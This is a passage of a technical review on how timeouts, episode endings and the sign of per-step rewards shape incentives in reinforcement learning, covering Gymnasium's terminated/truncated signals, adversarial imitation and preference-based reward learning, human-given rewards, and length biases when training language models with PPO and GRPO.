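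In another task from the same paper, a ball repeatedly pushes a cube to a target, earning a reward of 1 and getting a new target each time. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts reached far more targets. An algorithm that treats the timeout as an end gives little value to leaving the ball and cube well placed for the next target, because most episodes stop before that matters.

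Mishandling timeouts also damages learning from a replay buffer, where many algorithms store past steps to learn from repeatedly. Earlier research had found that a large buffer could slow learning badly, and Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a gridworld with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When they bootstrapped at timeouts, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. They attribute the slowdown to old records of timeouts, which mislead the current learner because how often the agent times out in a given state changes with its policy.

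Reda and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. Averaged over ten runs per task, bootstrapping at the time limit improved results significantly, particularly for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the other bodies, and HalfCheetah episodes can end only at that limit. This fits the explanation that timeouts cause the damage, since the correction should matter most where agents time out most often. Reda and colleagues add that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented, which makes published scores harder to compare.

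Bootstrapping at a time limit works only if the agent's value estimate for the last state reached is reasonably accurate. If every episode starts in the same place and stops early, the agent may never explore later states, so its estimates for them remain unreliable. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states.

Two alternatives depend less on that estimate. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes one in which the algorithm uses its current estimate for the final state as the target, so the last step of an interrupted episode changes nothing. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past the nominal limit, so the total reward from each earlier step is nearly complete. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1 per step, 459 extra steps reduce the missing part to less than 1. These steps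 take more simulation time, and the number needed rises steeply as γ approaches 1.

### How Gymnasium came to report two kinds of ending

Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym, gave the learning algorithm a single signal called "done" when an episode ended. An optional field recorded whether the cause was a time limit. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the documentation didn't explain this field, so many programmers did not know about it and treated every ending as a termination.

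The Farama Foundation, which develops Gymnasium, checked the first four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022. (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.) Only the tutorial for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library, handled the two endings correctly. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* call most deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect. Four tutorials are too few to establish that, but tutorials matter because beginners copy them.

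The developers considered making "done" carry extra information, or replacing it with a discount factor, as TensorFlow Agents does. They rejected both because old programs would have kept running and silently ignored the difference. A discount factor would also have brought part of the learning method into a library meant only for environments. They instead returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", which forces programmers to update their code. The change was optional in version 0.25 and became standard in 0.26.

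The new signals help only if the author of an environment sets them correctly. The Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* suggests that in most cases authors can rename "done" to "terminated" and set "truncated" to false, but tells those whose environments have reasons for truncation to read further. An author who makes only these two changes in an environment with a built-in time limit for training will still report timeouts as terminations.

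Some endings are hard to classify. Towers and colleagues count any ending that depends on the state as a termination and reserve truncation for time limits, but the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. If ordinary steps have negative rewards and leaving the area counts as a termination, the robot can escape further penalties by driving over the boundary. If leaving counts as a truncation, the robot gains nothing from the stop itself. But the algorithm then relies on its value estimate for a state outside the boundary, where the robot never acts, so no experience corrects errors in that estimate.

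### Software that still confuses the two

Some current software still uses a single signal for true endings and time-outs. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, compared a new library with PufferLib 3.0.0, which specialises in fast training. PufferLib provides one "done" flag per step and has no way to supply a value for an interrupted state. Zehnder developed the new library and so has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check this point in the code. The single flag is harmful in tasks where many episodes time out, but not where every episode reaches a true end.

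Even with two signals, an algorithm can bootstrap from the wrong state. Many simulators reset themselves after a timeout and return the first observation of the next episode. An algorithm that uses this observation credits the interrupted episode with the value of a fresh start, even if a robot was about to fall.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) name incorrect handling of timeouts as one of three reasons why SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, had fallen behind PPO in training with thousands of parallel simulations. They store the observation from just before the reset and recalculate its value each time the algorithm reuses the step, because an old estimate soon goes out of date. Their version of SAC matched or exceeded PPO's returns on the legged-robot tasks they tested. They also changed how the agent explores and how quickly information about rewards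 spreads, so the result does not show how much the timeout correction contributed.

The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a true end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the most common error in calculating returns. If a robot's fall ends the episode but the algorithm still adds the estimated value of the next state, it fails to learn that the robot loses its later rewards by falling. The book includes a short test that checks that the target equals the reward alone wherever "done" is 1. This test is correct if "done" marks only terminations. If it also marks timeouts, the test passes code that mishandles truncation and fails code that handles it correctly.

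### When to train for a deadline

Towers and colleagues illustrate the choice with a car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later, because nothing after the line matters. If the finish counts as a truncation, the car drives as if the race would go on, so it is slower over the set distance but safer towards the end.

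The right behaviour depends on whether the deployed system stops where the training episodes did, and a mismatch in either direction can do harm. The Hopper's dive is a good tactic in a 300-step contest but would be a serious fault in a robot that has to keep moving. Idling is the right choice if the agent's penalties stop at step 100, because it incurs a penalty of 63 and moving incurs 91. An agent trained for an unlimited task would move anyway and incur 28 more than necessary.

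When deadlines are real but vary, a clock showing the remaining time lets one policy handle all of them, as in the Queue of Cars. The clock can cause problems if the agent later works without a deadline. Suppose the idling agent is trained with a clock that counts down from 100, then deployed with the clock fixed at 100. At every step, it acts as if it had 100 steps left, for which idling is best, so it idles forever and incurs the full penalty of 100. It would move if the clock were fixed at 235 or more, but only if its training had included limits that long.

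## What happens when the reward is learned from people?

When a task is hard to describe in a formula, engineers can learn the reward from people instead. People can demonstrate the task, compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, or press a key to show approval while the agent works. None of these methods requires anyone to decide what an ordinary step is worth compared with the end of an episode. That relative value then depends on a formula in the software or a habit of the trainers, so the agent can end up with a living reward or a step penalty that nobody chose.

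### Turning a classifier's score into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. For each pair of state and action, it outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent gets more reward as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

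Several formulas can turn D into a reward. Three common ones give these values, using natural logarithms:

| Score D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rise with D, but because D lies between 0 and 1, the first is never negative and the second is never positive. The demonstrations affect the size of these rewards but cannot change their sign. Rewards after an episode ends count as zero, so continuing is never worth less than stopping under the first formula and never worth more under the second. If D is 0.5 on every step and γ is 0.99, ending the episode acts like a penalty of 69 under the first formula and a bonus of 69 under the second.

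The first formula therefore suits tasks where the expert stays upright for as long as possible, and the second suits tasks where the expert finishes quickly. An engineer who tries both and keeps the better one gives the agent information about the task that did not come from the demonstrations.

### A detour that earns more than the expert's route

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state task. The agent starts in state 1 and moves to state 2. From there, it can enter the goal, which ends the episode, or go back to state 1. The expert reaches the goal in two steps. The agent could instead go back once and reach the goal in four.

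Suppose the agent takes this detour and the classifier separates the expert's steps from the agent's as well as possible. The step from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so its score is 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so its score is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so the score for that step is 0 and its reward under −log(1 − D) is also 0.

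Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as about 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. (Natural logarithms would give 0.69 and 1.10, which only rescales the rewards.) At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- expert's route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- detour: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The detour earns more because the agent twice collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, and the step back delays it only briefly. The expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73. With the same rewards, going back and forth forever would earn about 15.

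These scores would change during training because the classifier keeps adapting to the agent. But even an agent that copied the expert perfectly would have a reason to switch to the detour. Both of the expert's steps would score 0.5, and if the step back still scored close to zero, the expert's route would earn 0.60 and the detour 0.89.

### High scores without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent could achieve from the sign of the reward alone. They used −log(1 − D) as the reward and fixed the classifier's output, D, at 0.5, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and carried no information about the expert. On Hopper, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from the demonstrations.

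The agent had in effect received only a living reward of 0.69 per step. Hopper's own scoring gives 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would also score about 1,000. A moderately good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from its expert.

The same formula, −log(1 − D), failed on tasks that reward speed. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and in a second, it had to push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the gripper in virtual reality. Without special treatment of episode endings, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. More demonstrations would not remove the cause, because the formula would still give a positive reward for hovering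 near the states that the expert visited.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues propose letting the classifier score the absorbing state as well. They add an input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and they extend both the expert's and the agent's finished episodes with steps in that state. The absorbing state then gets a high reward if the expert finishes and the agent rarely does, because it looks typical of the expert, and a low reward if the agent keeps falling and the expert never does.

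The three-state task shows why this works. Suppose again that the agent copies the expert perfectly, and that the absorbing state also scores 0.5. The agent then receives 0.301 on every step, both before and after the episode ends. The detour still gains 0.29 on the way to the goal, but it loses 0.59 by delaying the rewards in the absorbing state by two steps, so the expert's route is now better.

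With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks. However, the published algorithm also replaces the reward −log(1 − D) with log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the absorbing state.

According to Kostrikov and colleagues, that formula is not enough by itself. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the unskilled agent, so D is low and nearly all the rewards are negative. At D = 0.1, each step gives a reward of about −2.2. The agent can then learn to end episodes early before it has learned to imitate anything. This incentive is temporary, because the rewards would become less negative if the agent improved, but it still biases learning.

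### Tasks with several endings

Using a single absorbing state for all endings can mislead the agent if some of them are failures. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) studied this problem in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* and argued for using log D − log(1 − D) alone, which they call a neutral reward.

Their argument assumes a perfect classifier. Suppose it gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between wrong and right moves, starting with a wrong one, earns R on every second step, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). This exceeds R whenever γ is above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 50R. If a wrong move instead earns −R, as under the neutral reward, the same loop earns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is better at any γ.

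Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal (or at a time limit). The others have additional endings:

- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
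- In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. Their success rates were:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
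| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Under the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit, so the agents were stalling. The third row shows the opposite bias. With D fixed at 0.5, the agent has only a step penalty, which was enough to solve Empty without any demonstrations. In GoToDoor, it made the agent head for the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (The paper's text accordingly gives a success rate of 25% for this case, but its table gives 38%.)

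An agent trained with the learned absorbing-state reward succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about the rate expected from opening a random door. The expert's episodes all end with a door opening, so the absorbing state looks typical of the expert whichever door leads there. At γ = 0.99, the endless rewards in that state can outweigh a low reward for the single step of opening the wrong door. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so some of the poor performance may come from that change.

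The advantage of the neutral reward over log D is less certain. In the tasks with several endings, agents trained with log D had shorter episodes and lower success rates, most visibly in GoToDoor, as we would expect if log D biased them towards ending episodes. But each success rate comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the gap between 93% and 97% in GoToDoor is only about two episodes.

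### Why the neutral reward fails on walking robots

On simulated robots, the ranking reverses. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas on six control tasks. On a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's score, three of them performed as follows:

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
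| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, a fall or similar failure ends the episode. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode runs to its time limit, and all eight formulas scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The formula therefore mattered only where the agent could affect the episode's length, as the theory of constant shifts predicts.

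The success of the positive formula is compatible with the findings of Kostrikov and colleagues, although Wang presents the two as conflicting. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that the formula works when the agent should stay upright, and the failures they saw were on tasks that reward finishing quickly.

The neutral reward probably fails on the walking robots because it takes negative values early in training. A robot can end an episode by falling, which takes no skill, so it can escape the negative rewards before it learns to walk. Ending an episode is harder for a gridworld agent, which has to take several deliberate steps to reach a door or a patch of lava.

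Making the reward positive does not always work either. One of Wang's formulas, e^D, gives a reward between 1 and about 2.7 on every step, even when the agent acts nothing like the expert. It failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d, whereas using D itself, which ranges from 0 to 1, scored above 1 on both. Wang suggests that the guaranteed reward of 1 harms early learning. An excessive living reward had a similar effect in Reda and colleagues' Walker2d experiments, where the character stood still.

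### A pair of tasks that exposes the sign

A biased method can do well on a single test task, so *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a matched pair adapted from the three-state example. The agent can alternate between two states until a limit of ten steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is 1, so the best plan is to keep going. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the best plan is to end the episode as soon as possible. A method that always prolongs episodes, or always ends them early, passes only one of the two tasks.

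Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 training runs each. Two of them, including one from the open-source library `imitation`, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. An engineer therefore can't predict the bias from the name of a published algorithm alone, because implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases.

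### What comparisons between clips leave open

A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to judge which of two recorded clips is better. (Developers also train chatbots on such comparisons.) The usual model assumes that the person's choice depends on G, the sum of the rewards in each clip. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is then

P = 1/(1 + e^(G_B − G_A)).

The learning algorithm adjusts its estimate of the reward until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose two clips of 25 steps have reward sums of 5 and 3, so the model predicts that a person prefers the first with probability 0.88. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the sums to 30 and 28, and the probability is still 0.88. Adding any constant c to every step raises both sums by 25c and leaves their difference unchanged, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can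 determine c. If the agent can end an episode, that constant may determine whether the agent finishes the episode or prolongs it.

Freire and colleagues tested Christiano and colleagues' 2017 preference-learning method on the EarlyTerm tasks. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. Every step in these tasks has the same reward, so the comparisons carried no information, and the agent kept whatever reward its network's random starting values had produced. Some runs matched the expert, while others did no better than random.

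Clips of different lengths can reveal a constant c added to the reward at each step. If clip A has 25 steps and clip B ends after 10, the constant changes the difference between their total rewards by 15c. An algorithm can use this only if the data show that clip B ended and the algorithm counts the missing steps as zero, which is why the absorbing state is included in the data.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

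This solution assumes that people choose between clips by comparing their total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that they respond more to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. It proves that unlimited preferences based on regret would identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while preferences based on total reward fail to in several settings. In its experiments, the regret model also predicted real people's preferences better than the total-reward model did.

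Regret can reveal the constant because the constant affects which decisions are best. If each step earns −1, walking towards the goal is right and walking away is a mistake, while the opposite is true if each step earns 1. A person's preference between two equally long clips, one approaching the goal and one retreating, therefore indicates the sign of the reward per step.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards, the numbers it learns as rewards are estimates of each action's advantage, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes this error. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.

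Using exact advantages as rewards would not harm an optimal agent. With the same γ, the expected discounted sum of a policy's advantages equals its expected return minus the best return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But comparisons between equal-length clips still don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. Optimal actions have an advantage of exactly zero, so even a small constant can matter. At γ = 0.99, an error of +0.05 on every step acts like a penalty of 5 for ending the episode, and an error of −0.05 acts like a bonus of 5.

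### Choosing the sign on purpose

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) make the designer choose the sign of the rewards. They learn the rewards as a decision tree, a short set of rules that people can read, and test the method on simulated aircraft. The method first estimates a score for each recorded flight from the preferences. It then shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero, which makes all the derived rewards non-negative, or so that the highest is zero, which makes them all non-positive. The shift doesn't change how well the scores fit the preferences.

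For a landing task, where the end of an episode generally meant success, they made the rewards negative to discourage delay. In their other two tasks, every episode had the same length, so the sign of the rewards did not affect the agent's incentives. They chose positive rewards there because they found the resulting trees easier to interpret.

This approach makes the assumption explicit, but the designer has to know whether an ending is a success or a failure. If the aircraft could also end the episode by crashing, a negative reward on every step could give it an incentive to crash early. The experiments used preferences generated by a program, so they do not test how well the method works with human judgements.

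### Rewards given live by trainers

People can also reward an agent directly while they watch it. In Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, trainers pressed one key to give 1 and another to give −1. The agent learned a model of these responses and used the model's predictions as the reward.

Human trainers tend to reward more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, one on Tetris and one on a driving task, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave mostly positive reward.

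This generosity creates "positive circuits", Knox and Stone's term for loops in which the agent gains more reward than it loses. Without discounting, repeating such a loop earns the agent more than any reward at the goal, just as a living reward does.

They first tested this on the driving task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took fixed reward models from 19 trainers and trained agents on each with different discount factors. At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit under all 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, it did so under 18. With every model, the agent collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so poor learning does not explain the failures.

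Those trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which respond only to the reward for the current step. They might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a 30-cell gridworld with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The shortest route took 19 steps, and the session stopped after five successes or 300 steps. Success again fell as γ rose. Although each group had only seven to ten people, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

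The trainers did partly adapt. At γ = 0, all of them gave mostly positive reward, but at 0.99 and above, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. (A later article by Knox and Stone gives 86.6% instead of 83.3%.) Asking trainers to be stricter is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because a single positive circuit is enough to cause it.

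Earlier researchers had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 with human reward, well below the usual values. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight. Knox and Stone's results justify such heavy discounting for tasks that end at a goal. But an agent that discounts this heavily needs guidance at every step, so the trainer can't simply reward it at the goal and leave it to find the way.

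### Removing the end of the episode

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried a different solution by making the gridworld a continuing task. When the agent reached the goal, it moved back to the start, and rewards after that point still counted towards its earlier choices.

Suppose a trainer's rewards average 0.5 per step along the 19-step route to the goal and 0.3 per step around some loop. At γ = 0.99, the values are:

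| Task | Walking to the goal | Going round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at the goal | 8.7 | 30 |
| Agent returns to the start | 50 | 30 |

In the continuing version, the agent no longer loses future reward by reaching the goal, so it prefers whichever route has the higher average reward per step. A loop that earned more per step than the route to the goal would still trap it, but the trainer now only has to reward good behaviour more than bad, and no longer has to keep the total reward of every loop at or below zero.

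The experiment supported this reasoning. Agents in the continuing gridworld generally performed well at every discount factor below 1 that Knox and Stone tested. They describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward with relatively long time steps. They also found evidence that a high discount factor helps trainers show the agent where the goal is, so it can find a new route when the environment changes.

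These agents could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in large tasks. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated states near the agent's current position, performance fell even in the continuing version, probably because all value estimates started at zero. When rewards are mostly positive, places the agent has visited soon look better than places it has not, so it has little reason to explore, whereas a step penalty encourages exploration. Changing the episode structure can therefore remove the incentive to avoid the goal but leave a learning bias that also keeps the agent from reaching it.

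## Do these incentives appear when language models are trained?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a model of people's preferences or, in maths and programming, from a program that checks the answer. The language model controls how long its answer is, so a badly chosen reward can make it stop too soon or write far too much. However, it usually receives a single score at the end of its answer, rather than a reward on every step as a robot usually does.

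### Tokens, turns and endings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token counts as a step, the state is the question plus the text so far. The episode terminates when the model writes a special token that ends its answer. If the answer reaches a length cap first, the cap truncates the episode.

For an agent that uses tools, a step can instead be a turn, in which the agent issues a command, such as a search, and reads the result. The episode terminates when the agent declares the task finished, and is truncated if the agent reaches the turn limit.

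The effect of discounting depends on what counts as a step. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that if a whole answer is one action, a question-and-answer episode is one step long, so γ cannot affect its length. Treating a whole conversation with tools as one action effectively fixes γ at 1, which removes any incentive to finish in fewer turns. If each token is a step, γ could matter, but according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training software sets it to 1.

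With one score at the end and no discounting, the return equals the score, however long the answer is. Adding a constant to every score is harmless because the model receives it only once per episode. Length matters again if the designer penalizes each token or turn, discounts rewards, or treats answers that reach the length cap differently.

### When guessing beats solving

Suppose a full solution takes 5,000 tokens and is correct with probability 0.3, while a guess takes 50 tokens and is correct with probability 0.02. A correct answer receives a reward of 1. If each token reduces the reward by 0.0001, the full solution has an expected return of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the guess has 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, so guessing has the higher expected return.

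| Rule | Full solution | Guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.300 | 0.020 | Solution |
| Cost of 0.00005 per token | 0.050 | 0.018 | Solution |
| Cost of 0.0001 per token | −0.200 | 0.015 | Guess |
| γ = 0.9999 per token | 0.182 | 0.020 | Solution |
| γ = 0.999 per token | 0.002 | 0.019 | Guess |
| Answers over 4,000 tokens score 0 | 0 | 0.020 | Guess |

By the quitting condition, guessing has a higher return than the solution when the penalty per token exceeds 0.28/4,950, or about 0.000057. If rewards are discounted instead, guessing has the higher return when γ is below about 0.99945. A discount factor of 0.99, common in robot control, would reduce the solution's reward to almost zero.

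Whether a model should guess or work the problem out also depends on its skill. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a model earns more reward by working the problem out if it then solves it more than about 52% of the time. A weaker model may get stuck guessing, just as an unskilled agent can get stuck ending episodes early under a step penalty.

If the length penalty applied only to correct answers, the solution would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the guess still about 0.02. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) uses a related rule, which compares the lengths of correct answers to the same question and centres the penalties on zero. The rule's stated purpose is to keep the model from sacrificing accuracy to give shorter answers.

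### Reward sign and answer length under PPO

Answers often grow longer during training even without a reward for length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this growth to how PPO calculates its updates, though many researchers had taken it as a sign of deeper reasoning.

PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. Each token gets an advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than the critic predicted. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The advantage is the sum of the critic's later prediction errors, each multiplied by a factor λ (lambda), commonly 0.95, for every token of distance.

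Suppose the critic's prediction hardly changes until the last token, where the score differs from it by R. A token k places before the end has an advantage of λ^k·R. In a long answer, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), which is 20R when λ = 0.95. PPO software usually divides this total by the number of tokens, T, which gives an average of 20R/T. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the average is −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 5,000.

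The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is roughly the negative of this average. Fatemi and colleagues therefore conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length, but the effect of errors in the critic's predictions grows with the length of the answer.

Comparing losses doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because PPO changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written rather than choosing between answers by their loss. The formula also suggests a more direct mechanism. The final token receives all of R, while a token 100 places earlier receives 0.6% of it, so when R is negative, the update mainly makes the model less likely to stop where it did.

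To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always −0.5. As training went on, the answers grew longer and the loss fell. Since the final reward was the same at every length, the growth must have come from the learning algorithm.

The theorem assumes that R has the same sign as the reward, which may not be true. Here, an accurate critic would predict −0.5, which would make R zero and remove the effect. The experiment also used only one reward value, so it doesn't show that a constant positive reward would have shortened answers to the same problems.

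In another experiment, they trained on eight maths problems that the models could sometimes solve. The answers became much shorter without an explicit length penalty:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
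| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |

Accuracy rose on a set of science questions but fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on every maths test, although Fatemi and colleagues describe it as preserved. The reward may also have encouraged brevity directly. An answer without a boxed result received −1, while a wrong boxed result received −0.5, so a model that ran out of space before giving its result would receive the lower reward.

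### Length bias in GRPO

GRPO, another widely used algorithm, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage assigned to every token in that answer. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the scores.

The length bias comes from a later step, in which GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. After the division, each token has a weight of about −0.0012 in a 500-token wrong answer and about −0.00012 in a 5,000-token one. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

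In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the update that would maximise the expected score. This update adds up the contributions of an answer's tokens without dividing by length. If the advantages are held fixed, dividing by length amounts to maximising the advantage per token, so a wrong answer is penalised less the longer it is, even though the task's reward is no higher for longer wrong answers.

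Dividing by length gives long answers too little weight, because the correct update needs the full sum. Fatemi and colleagues object that the effect on the loss is less simple, since a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum. This is true of the loss's numerical value, but it doesn't correct the weighting. Both papers predict that GRPO encourages longer answers when advantages are negative.

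Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers got longer under both versions while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, they kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test questions. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length correction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation, finding that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

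The same problem affects some PPO software. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, and all five divided by answer length, although the published PPO formula does not.

The effects on length so far come from two places:

| Source of the effect | Where it arises | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token or turn | Objective | Shorter answers, including quick failures |
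| γ below 1 | Objective | Earlier successes |
| Zero score above a length cap | Objective | Answers that fit under the cap |
| λ below 1 with averaging over tokens in PPO | Estimator | Longer answers after negative surprises |
| Division by answer length in GRPO | Estimator | Longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones |

Here the objective is the expected return, and the estimator is the calculation the algorithm uses to improve it. A perfect optimiser would still respond to the first three effects but not the last two.

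GRPO can also shorten answers to problems the model never solves. If every answer in a group scores zero, every advantage is also zero, and the score no longer affects the update. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four unsolvable problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The only remaining influence was a penalty for departing from the original model. They suggest that short answers incur less of this penalty, which would make it a hidden incentive to write less, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

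### Scoring capped answers as failures

A length cap can act as a penalty if every response that exceeds it scores zero. The model then has an incentive to finish within the cap, even with a guess. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *DLER* to shorten the responses of reasoning models, which write out long calculations before answering.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO and a cap of 4,000 tokens became steadily less accurate on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Normalising advantages over the whole training batch, instead of within each group, raised accuracy by about three percentage points with the same cap and a similar output length. Both versions had the same reward, so much of the loss was due to a bias in learning.

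The cap also removed much of the information in the rewards. At the start of training, nearly half of the questions had all 16 answers score zero, mostly because the answers were too long. The remaining questions were easier, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve with short answers. Its answers later settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the cap allowed 4,000.

The full DLER method replaces questions whose answers all score zero or all score one. It also loosens the limit on updates to rare tokens. With these changes, answers quickly became shorter, then lengthened again, using more of the allowance.

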